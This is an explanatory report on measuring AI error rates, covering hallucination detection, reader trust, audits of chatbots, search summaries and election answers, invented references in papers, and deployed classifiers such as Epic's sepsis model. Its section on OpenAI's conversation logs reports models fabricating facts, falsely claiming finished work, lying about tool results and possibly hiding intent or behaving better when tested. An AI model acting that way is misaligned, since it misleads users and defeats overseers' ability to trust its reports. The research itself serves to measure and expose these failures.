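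*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why labelled errors help. It proves that learning to detect hallucinations from correct statements alone is equivalent to identifying a language from example sentences, a classical problem known to be very hard. Reliable detection becomes possible when the detector also sees labelled errors. The result resembles the one for unfamiliar inputs, where a detector cannot learn from familiar examples alone where to draw the boundary.

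Detecting errors takes less computation if the detector uses the probabilities that a model computes as it writes. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) calculates the entropy of the model's choice at each token, which is high when many tokens are plausible. It then compares the average and maximum entropy in an answer with the entropies of individual tokens in answers known to be sound. For example, if the average is higher than 60% of those token entropies and the maximum is higher than 99% of them, the answer's score is √(0.60 × 0.99), or 0.77. Across ten models and eight sets of questions, this method did about as well as methods that need five or more answers to each question.

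Villani and colleagues also prove that their detector becomes more reliable as answers get longer. The proof assumes that entropy is higher when the model is hallucinating, so it does not cover errors the model makes with high confidence. Longer answers also tend to have a higher maximum entropy, even when they are sound. If 1% of the tokens in sound answers have very high entropy, and tokens are independent, about 10% of sound ten-token answers contain at least one such token, compared with 63% of sound 100-token answers.

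### Why a model answers anyway

A model can answer even when it contains evidence that it should abstain. Anthropic described one mechanism in 2025, in which familiar names suppress a "can't answer" circuit that is active by default. If a name is familiar but the requested fact is not, the model may invent the fact. This would fit Fan and colleagues' finding that models invented details about obscure real things more often than about made-up ones.

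In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They compared the model's scores for the first token of its reply, subtracting the highest score among tokens that begin a reply such as "I don't know" from the highest score among tokens that begin an ordinary answer. A positive margin means the model is inclined to answer. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

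They tested ten open models on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones had no known answer, were about passages that did not contain the answer, or needed a document that had been removed. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models had information about which questions they could not answer. But the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

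To find the components responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and other main processing block. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. In one run the training also pushed all the gates open, and in another it pushed them all closed. The components whose gates resisted this push made up the circuit, typically about 5% of the model. Those that favoured answering tended to be in earlier layers than those that favoured abstaining.

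The researchers then changed the strength of these components. The last row of the table is for a small separate classifier that makes the decision itself, using the components' contributions as input. Its figure for unanswerable questions is calculated from the published accuracy and refusal rate.

| Change | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
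| Abstaining components amplified, up to threefold | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Answering components amplified, up to threefold | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Separate classifier | about 24.5% | 12.7% |

Amplifying either group of components had much the same effect as moving a threshold. With far stronger amplification, the answering components almost eliminated unnecessary refusals, but the abstaining components could not eliminate unsupported answers. Removing the answering components made the models answer more often, not less, and made them much worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so these components also carry information about whether a question is answerable.

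The separate classifier reduced both errors, though most of its gain came from fewer unnecessary refusals. It would still have let through answers to about a quarter of the unanswerable questions. Semantic entropy did far worse on the same task, with average AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.60. The study does not cover wrong answers to answerable questions, which account for most errors in closed-book tests. The classifier also needs access to a model's internal activations, which users of a commercial chatbot do not have.

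### How readers rate wrong answers

Readers can be tested like detectors, by comparing their ratings of right and wrong answers. In *When Should I Trust This* (2026), participants rated chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine before learning which were correct. Right answers averaged 3.78 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.63. The difference was statistically significant but small, at 0.16 standard deviations. If the ratings roughly follow bell curves, a right answer had about a 55% chance of being rated higher than a wrong one, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.55. This figure is not directly comparable with those from the detector tests, which used different questions.

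The experiment also varied what the chatbot displayed beside its answers. Answers shown with only their sources received an average accuracy rating of 3.79, compared with 3.66 for answers shown with a confidence percentage. This difference was nearly as large as that between right and wrong answers, but fell just short of statistical significance. Müller and colleagues warn that citations may raise trust more than reliability, because they are easier to display than to verify.

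There is some evidence that readers are more discerning than the other experiment suggests. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* reports that people rated medically accurate content as significantly more credible than misinformation in every format, and that the chatbot format did not raise credibility overall. The results are compatible with the smaller effect in the other experiment, since both found that readers can tell accurate from inaccurate content better than chance. However, readers who do only slightly better than chance will still accept many wrong answers.

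Readers often lack the knowledge to judge medical advice. PsyPost's *startling study finds people overtrust ai generated medical advice* describes an experiment in which members of the public rated low-accuracy AI responses similarly to doctors' responses. Participants also said they were likely to follow the potentially harmful advice in the AI responses, including advice to seek unnecessary medical attention.

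Style also affects trust. McVerry's *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which a more conversational chatbot made people less wary of machines, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, suggests that conversational answers seem tailored because they address the user's exact question. *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Век, covers what appears to be the same experiment and reports that it involved 477 adults and health advice. The article adds that checking the facts protected people, but only half of them did it.

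Wrong advice can also make people more confident. PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek* reports on five experiments by Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People who received advice from an AI that was often wrong gave right answers a third as often as people without it, but were more than twice as confident. The questions were hard to answer from memory, so participants had little knowledge to check the advice against. The threefold drop therefore shows how far people can follow a bad adviser, but it doesn't measure how much harm a mostly accurate one would do.

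### When people are free to check

In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people were given six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. Participants saw the chatbot's answer by default and could consult any other source, as people can in ordinary use, while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some of the wrong answers were quite plausible. For example, the chatbot named a species of mosquito instead of a tigress from Champawat when asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people.

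People still accepted wrong answers. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how far they already trusted chatbots, and not on the answer itself. Some checked every time and others never did. This is a poor use of effort, because an answer's chance of being checked has little to do with its chance of being wrong. A warm conversational style made people agree more often with the chatbot when it was wrong.

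People who consulted another AI system were more accurate on average, while those who searched the web were not. Participants chose their own sources, so the second AI system may not have caused the improvement. Consulting one may help only when the two systems make different errors. Participants also earned just £0.10 per question answered, so they had little reason to check, and much less than someone deciding whether to take a medicine would have.

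Yazan and colleagues also describe earlier work with similar results. In one experiment on medical questions, people with access to an AI checked facts significantly less and did worse than people without it. Web searches reduced blind agreement with the AI but did not close the gap between the two groups. In a separate series of experiments, searching for information about false or misleading news articles made people 18–22% more likely to rate them as true.

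People can rarely check everything. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of utterances in conversations where people seek information contain a claim worth checking. Müller and colleagues report that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easier to verify, but not when they only look authoritative. Tools that make people think before accepting an answer can also reduce over-reliance.

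### Why surveys undercount errors

Researchers can also learn about errors from users' reports. Müller and colleagues mention an analysis of app-store reviews in which users complained of invented content, missing sources, confident mistakes and failures to correct an error on request. Such complaints show which kinds of error people notice, but they cannot give an error rate because people don't report errors they miss.

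Surveys of clinicians, lawyers or software developers have the same weakness. Suppose two groups of lawyers each receive 20 wrong answers a month. One group checks half of all answers and reports ten errors, while the other checks one in 20 and reports one. In the survey, the second group's system would look ten times as reliable, although both systems are equally bad. The bias grows if wrong answers make people more confident, as they did in the film experiments, because the people who were misled most would report the fewest problems.

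Survey results can also be distorted by who replies. If 1,000 people receive a survey, 100 reply, and 60 of those report an error, the published figure is 60%. If people who had met an error were more likely to reply, the true figure among all 1,000 could be as low as 6%. It could also be far above 60%, because users may not notice the errors they meet. A survey can still show whether users have met a particular problem at all, and a repeated survey can show changes in what they notice, provided their checking habits stay the same.

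### Can human review catch what detectors miss?

Human review adds most when people catch errors that the detector misses. Suppose a detector flags 44 of 100 wrong answers and a reader doubts 25. If the two are independent, they catch 58 between them. If the reader doubts only answers that the detector has also flagged, they catch 44, the same as the detector alone. There is reason to expect some overlap, because a fluent answer that the model repeats every time has low semantic entropy and also gives a reader no obvious reason for doubt.

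The experiments above mostly tested members of the public on questions they could not answer themselves, so they do not show what share of errors a specialist would catch. People can judge answers consistently when checking is their assigned task. The three people who assessed answers for *The Illusion of Progress* followed written guidelines and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. A reviewer can also open a cited source or examine the patient, which a detector of inconsistency cannot do. The lawyers who filed invented citations could have caught them by looking up the cases.

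An organisation cannot assume that its reviewers catch the errors its detectors miss, but it can measure how often they do. It could plant known errors among ordinary outputs, including some that the detectors do not flag, and count how many the reviewers find under their normal workload. It would also need to count the correct outputs that the reviewers reject.

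## Error rates of chatbots in live use

Most of the tests described so far used questions that researchers chose, often for their difficulty, so they cannot show how often a chatbot is wrong in ordinary use. To estimate that rate more closely, companies can examine their own logs, outsiders can put questions to the live products, and researchers can search published work for errors copied from chatbots.

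### What OpenAI counted in its logs

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), all at OpenAI, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They used software to remove account details and other identifying information. GPT-5 then checked the last reply in each sampled conversation against 20 fixed categories of misbehaviour. The table shows GPT-5.4's four most common categories over two weeks in March 2026.

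| Category | What the grader looked for | Per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | Information presented as true although the model's own reasoning indicates that it is not | 322 |
| Misrepresented work completion | A claim to have finished a task or answered a question, when the model had not | 259 |
| Concealed uncertainty | Uncertain or incomplete information presented as certain or complete | 247 |
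| Lying about tools | Misstated tool outputs, or invented results attributed to a tool | 207 |

A rate of 322 per 100,000 is about one reply in 310. Someone who received ten typical replies a day would get about 12 fabricated facts a year. The four categories together cover about 1% of replies, or less if some replies belong to more than one.

The "fabricated facts" category leaves out every error that the model makes with confidence, so its rate is not the rate of factual error. Suppose a user asks for the source of a statistic. The reply counts if the model's reasoning shows that it has no source and will supply a plausible one. If the model gives a wrong source and its reasoning shows no sign of doubt, the reply does not count, although the user receives the same false reference.

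The measured rate also depends on the model writing down its doubts. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may produce reasoning that is harder to read or learn to hide their intent. The measured rate could then fall even if users received as many false statements as before.

Fabricated facts are rare enough that even a small grader error rate can distort the measured rate. If the grader wrongly flagged one sound reply in every 1,000, it would add about 100 false flags per 100,000 replies, nearly a third of the measured rate of fabricated facts. The team reused graders that OpenAI had already validated, but acknowledges that they may be imperfect.

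The sample also leaves out a lot of what people do with OpenAI's models. It covers only the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer, and only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes ChatGPT Enterprise, the programming tool Codex, temporary chats, OpenAI employees and all traffic through the API, which other companies use to build products on the models. It also excludes conversations with file attachments, such as requests to summarize an uploaded contract.

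One clear advantage of logs over tests is that models seldom mistake ordinary conversations for tests. GPT-5.2, when asked to tell the two apart, classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the material from each group of traditional tests. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test would look safer in the traditional tests than it is in use.

### Forecasting errors by replaying old conversations

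The study mainly aimed to forecast these rates before a model's release. The researchers took conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a random user message, and had the new model write the next reply. The grader counted misbehaviour in these replies, and that rate was the forecast. After the release, the same grader counted misbehaviour in real conversations with the new model.

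The researchers fixed their final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the release but before they looked at the real results. All figures in this table are per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Misrepresented work completion | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
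| Calculator hacking | 11 | 2 | 35 |

The replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose by a fifth. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", which was 21 times as common as predicted. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do a sum and behaves as if it had searched for something.

Without replay, a forecaster could assume that every rate would stay the same. Replay came closer than this for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. The score measures how improbable the observed counts were under each forecast, so large misses in common categories weigh heavily, and replay lost slightly more on fabricated facts than it gained on lying about tools. Replay did better when rates moved, beating the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories that changed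 by a factor of at least 1.5. However, a developer does not know before the release which categories those will be.

To find the cause of the forecast errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The replay should have reproduced the rates seen in live use, but it did not for the categories with the worst forecasts. Without this mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate the replayed replies differed from that of the live product, and they have since corrected the difference.

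Tool use is harder to replay because the web pages and files that a model saw at the time cannot easily be restored. For coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the team had another model simulate the tools' responses. A third model then compared a real session with a simulated one and tried to identify the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original conversation, the code as it stood that day, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

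A forecast that is accurate when a model is released can become inaccurate while the model is in use. For a typical category, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than it changed from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI adjusted the models' instructions after release.

### The same questions every day

Outsiders without access to a company's logs can test its chatbot by asking it questions. The UK fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026. *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* (Disrupts, 2026) reports that five models were tested. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the answers by hand on five criteria: factual accuracy, openness about sources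 and uncertainty, whether the information was current, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. However, the chatbots repeatedly presented old information as current. Several also gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it, which could mislead someone in Scotland about an entitlement. In a few cases, answers to the same question were clearly inconsistent over time, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

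A test that asks each question once will often miss intermittent errors. If a chatbot answers a question wrongly on one day in seven, a single test has an 86% chance of recording the answer as right. Repeating the questions daily exposes these errors but does not widen the range of subjects tested. Five models answering 22 questions a day for 70 days would produce 7,700 answers, but these would still be poor evidence of how the models would answer other questions.

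The choice of questions also affected Full Fact's own results. *A benchmark for AI to build trust* (Full Fact, 2026) reports that chatbots made dozens of major errors when asked about fake images and false claims circulating online in an August trial. Those questions covered claims that had already misled people, so chatbots are likely to make more errors on them than on a list that includes simple facts.

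### Answers about the news

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the best-known audit of live chatbots, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Each broadcaster asked 30 set questions, such as "Who is the pope?" and "Can Trump run for a third term?", according to Above the Law's *Stat(s) Of The Week*. Journalists judged more than 2,700 answers on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialising and context.

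The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, or 81% if smaller faults are included. According to Library Learning Space, the two main types of significant problem were serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, in 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, in 20%. An answer can therefore count towards the 45% because of its sourcing, even if everything in it is true.

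Gemini also raised the average considerably. beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* reports significant problems in 76% of Gemini's answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three had significant problems in about 35% of theirs on average.

This was the second round of the research. The BBC ran the first round alone and published it in February 2025. Tech.co's *Study* reports that about half of the answers in that first round had significant problems. The BBC's own results improved somewhat between the rounds. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, which would be useful because all four products have changed a great deal since.

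The judges were professionals who knew the subject, which is an advantage over automatic grading. But they worked for organisations with an interest in the outcome. The EBU and BBC argue in their report that publishers need more control over how AI assistants use their content, and a high error rate supports that argument. This is a reason to give more weight to the 20% figure for accuracy than to the figures for sourcing and editorialising, which depend more on judgement.

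### AI summaries in search results

Many people read AI answers without opening a chatbot, because Google shows a generated summary, called an AI Overview, above its search results. *The New York Times* asked the start-up Oumi to test these summaries, and Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), the Times article as reprinted in The Star, reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%.

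Over the same period, the links under the answers became less useful for checking them. The share of correct answers citing pages that did not fully support them rose from 37% in October to 56% in February. As a result, the share of all searches that produced an answer both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%. The system can also answer wrongly while linking to a page that contains the correct information. When asked when Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, it linked to the organisation's own page, which lists him, but stated that there was no record of his induction.

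Google objected that the test contained incorrect information and did not reflect what people search for. Both objections are partly valid. The searches came from SimpleQA, whose questions OpenAI chose to be difficult. If about 3% of its questions are faulty, as earlier estimates suggest, they could account for up to a third of the 9% of answers marked wrong in February. Oumi also used an AI system to mark the answers, which adds further errors.

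The article's most striking claim, that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, has less support than the audit itself. The figure comes from multiplying the error rate by Google's five trillion searches a year. This assumes that every search produces an AI Overview, and that people looking for a shop's opening hours get wrong answers as often as people who ask SimpleQA questions.

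The Decoder points out that the audit did not test whether people would have learned more from ordinary search results. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, describes an experiment that allows a partial comparison. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested chatbots and search engines on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically, but the AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots.

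### One election, many error rates

Several groups audited AI answers about the US midterm elections of November 2026, and their results show how much an error rate depends on the questions asked and how errors are defined. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) comes closest to meeting Google's objection, because its prompts came word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which reflect popular searches. The researchers tested seven products, including AI Overviews, with prompts on 63 close races.

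Three other audits used different tasks or definitions. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports on a study of answers about voting. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) covers a review of 3,000 voter guides written by chatbots. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a test in which experts judged answers from four chatbots.

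| Audit | What counted as a fault | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good, all questions | Clear factual error | 5.1% |
| The same, questions on how to vote | Error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| The same, questions on how to vote | Any outdated or inaccurate fact | 13.9% |
| Study reported by Nix | Incomplete or outdated answer | nearly a third |
| Review reported by Wilkins | Basic information wrong in a voter guide | up to 48% |
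| Forum AI, questions on the midterms | Factual error, partisan lean or a citation of foreign state-controlled media | 90% |

Careful studies could therefore support both a headline that AI is wrong about the election 5% of the time and one that puts the figure at 90%. The 5.9% figure is probably the most useful for a voter, because it counts only errors that could make someone miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

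An average across products also hides large differences. On questions about how to vote, Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings in an NPR story that combined this audit with NPR's own test. The products also left some questions unanswered, returning a refusal, an error message or nothing for 32% of the voting questions in Spanish and 14% of the same questions in English.

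### Invented references in published papers

A chatbot's errors usually stay in private conversations, but anyone can check an invented reference that a researcher has copied into a paper. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers published since 2020. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

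Their software looked up each title in two large databases of academic work and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed references to things such as websites, and the software extracted the remaining titles again and repeated the search. This left 1.54% unmatched. The last step was a search of Google Scholar, which covers more obscure publications.

Some real references still have no match, because they are oddly formatted or no database lists them. The researchers therefore did not label any individual reference as invented. The share of unmatched references was stable until late 2022, before chatbots came into wide use, and the researchers counted only the excess above that level. For example, if 1.0% of references had no match in 2021 and 1.4% had none in 2025, the estimated share of invented references in 2025 would be 0.4%.

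| Collection | Invented references, August 2025 |
|---|---|
| bioRxiv | 0.21% |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% |
| arXiv | 0.39% |
| SSRN | 1.91% |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that these collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025, assuming that trends up to August continued through December. The method cannot prove that a chatbot wrote any particular reference. However, the excess was larger in papers whose wording suggested AI assistance and in fields that used AI more, and it is hard to think of another cause of this pattern.

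The estimate is probably too low. It counts only titles that do not exist, so a real paper cited for something it does not contain passes as correct. Fan and colleagues found that models make this error far more often than they invent titles. The Google Scholar step also accepts any title that several papers cite, so an invented reference that authors copy from one another eventually counts as real. The researchers found a growing number of such entries.

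Review catches few invented references. Of those in bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% remained in the published version. Most affected papers contain only a few, scattered among real ones, which makes them hard to spot. Some contain many more. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes a paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were invented.

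Other researchers count papers instead of references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three leading language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 56,000 papers, of which 1.07% contained invalid references. The 56,000 papers had 2.2 million references, or about 39 each. If each affected paper had a single invalid reference, the rate per reference would be about 0.03%.

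Studies also differ in what they call invented. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes an analysis of 100 hallucinated references from a machine-learning conference, in which 66 were complete fabrications. The others had several wrong details but were not entirely invented. A title search will catch the fabrications but may miss a reference that pairs a real title with the wrong authors.

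These figures do not measure how often a chatbot invents references when asked for them. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* reports an experiment in which GPT-4o invented 35 of 176 references, or 19.9%. The rate was 6% for depression, a heavily studied condition, and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. The rate in published papers can be much lower because authors take only some of their references from chatbots and catch some of the invented ones. If authors took 5% of their references from a chatbot, 20% of those were invented, and the authors caught 60% of the inventions, the published rate would be 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.40, or 0.4%, about the same as the measured rate for arXiv.

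### Why the rates differ so much

The rates from these different methods range from about 0.3% to 45%, even without the broadest definitions from the election audits.

| Measurement | Counted among | Who chose the questions | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | ChatGPT replies | Users | False statement that the model's reasoning marked as untrue | 0.32% |
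| Zhao and colleagues, arXiv | All references in papers | Authors of the papers | Title that does not exist | 0.39% |
| Oumi's audit, February 2026 | Searches | OpenAI, for a difficult test | Wrong answer | 9% |
| EBU, accuracy only | Answers about news | Broadcasters | Major problem of accuracy | 20% |
| EBU, all criteria | Answers about news | Broadcasters | Any significant problem | 45% |

The two rates differ partly because they have different denominators. Many ChatGPT replies, such as a politer version of a user's email, contain nothing that could be factually wrong, whereas every question in the news study asked for facts. The narrow definition of fabricated facts also widens the gap. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 30,000 of 100,000 replies answer factual questions and that 10% of those, or 3,000, contain an error. If one in ten of these errors were acknowledged in the model's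 reasoning, the logs would show 300 fabricated facts per 100,000 replies, which is close to OpenAI's figure, even though one factual answer in ten was wrong. A rate of 0.3% in the logs and a rate of 9% in an audit therefore need not conflict.

The choice of questions can make just as much difference. An audit usually gives each question equal weight, but users ask some questions far more often than others. If a chatbot correctly answers a question that a million people ask and wrongly answers one that a thousand people ask, an audit of those two questions will report an error rate of 50%, even though only about 0.1% of the people received a wrong answer.

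Errors can be serious even when they are rare. An invented title in a list of 40 references may mislead nobody, but a wrong voter registration deadline can keep someone from voting. OpenAI's categories describe what the model did rather than how it affected the user, so an invented film quotation and an invented drug dose each count as one error.

A more direct measurement would have people check the facts in answers to a random sample of users' own questions. Outsiders could take the questions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers held with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024, and put them to any company's model, though the questions would be at least two years old. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models to forecast misbehaviour rather than factual errors. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared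 with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent private data.

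## Error rates of deployed classifiers and decision systems

Classifiers are harder to audit in live use than chatbots, because people rarely follow up the cases a classifier doesn't flag. An organisation can therefore know its system's positive predictive value precisely but have little idea of its sensitivity.

### Sampling the unflagged cases

Staff can estimate how many cases a system missed by checking a random sample of the cases it did not flag. Suppose a system flags 2,000 of 100,000 cases, and staff find that 600 of the flags are right. They then check a random 1,000 of the other 98,000 cases and find three real ones. If the same share holds for all 98,000, the system missed about 294 cases and its sensitivity is 600/894, or 67%.

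With a count as small as three, though, another sample of the same size could easily have contained one real case or seven. The table shows how uncertain the estimate is and how that uncertainty changes if staff check ten times as many cases and find ten times as many misses.

| Unflagged cases checked | Real cases found | Estimated misses | 95% interval for misses | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
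| 1,000 | 3 | 294 | 61 to 857 | 41% to 91% |
| 10,000 | 30 | 294 | about 200 to 420 | 59% to 75% |

With the smaller sample, the staff cannot tell a good system from one that misses more than half of the real cases. They can learn more from the same number of checks by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where misses should be most common, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. But they still have to check some cases that scored far below the threshold. The skin program described earlier gave a shingles case a 1.00 probability of being hives, so an audit limited to doubtful cases would have missed it.

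### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known audit of a deployed classifier examined software that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs and often kills. Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. They established the outcome of every stay instead of a sample.

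The model calculated a risk score every 15 minutes, and a score of 6 or more counted as an alert. To find the real cases, the researchers applied public surveillance criteria, along with diagnostic codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ failure, to all the stays. The published totals give these four cells:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (2,552) | 843 | 1,709 |
| No sepsis (35,903) | 6,128 | 29,775 |

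The model's sensitivity was 33% and its positive predictive value was 12%. It raised alerts in 18% of stays, so alerts issued at random would have caught about 18% of the sepsis cases. Most of the correct alerts came too late to help or were unnecessary. Only 183 of the 843 correct alerts were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to deal with alerts in 38 stays to find each of those patients.

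About one in 18 stays without an alert involved sepsis, so an audit of a random sample of 1,000 such stays would have found about 54 missed cases. That would have put sensitivity between roughly 28% and 40%, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem. Sampling works much better here than in the first example because misses were so common.

*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Epic's fact sheet gave the model an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The Michigan researchers measured 0.63. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis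 differently. Epic had identified sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and not very meaningful clinically.

Timing can also make a model look better than it is. The original model's inputs included antibiotics. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score rises, and the model appears to predict a disease the doctor has already recognised. In a study of 77,582 patients, summarised by 2 Minute Medicine, Kamran and colleagues therefore tested the model on scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis and from before treatment began.

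Epic's sepsis model also performed weakly outside Michigan. Its average AUC was 0.65 in a review of outside evaluations of Epic's prediction tools published up to August 2025, according to TechTarget. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses.

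### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, each hospital's version is trained on local data and predicts sepsis as defined by the clinical definition Sepsis-3 instead of by billing codes. By August 2025, organisations with a total of 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

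*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems after each had switched to the new version of Epic's model. The new version outperformed the original at every site and every threshold. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. The new version's results were in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86.

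To compare the sites, the researchers chose thresholds that gave a sensitivity of 60%. This choice means the model missed 40% of the sepsis cases in the analysis. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so they excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. The last column of the table shows what sensitivity would be if those patients counted as missed.

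| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases without a usable score | Sensitivity including them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% | 42% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% | 51% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% | 48% |

Doctors may not need an alert for someone who arrives in a critical state, so the last column is a pessimistic measure. It is still more relevant than the AUC for a hospital that wants to know how many of its sepsis patients will get a useful warning.

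The thresholds differ so much that no hospital could safely copy another's. MetroHealth had the best AUC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The researchers think the model is better at predicting sepsis that begins before admission than sepsis that develops in hospital, which would explain why it did best at the sites where cases appeared early.

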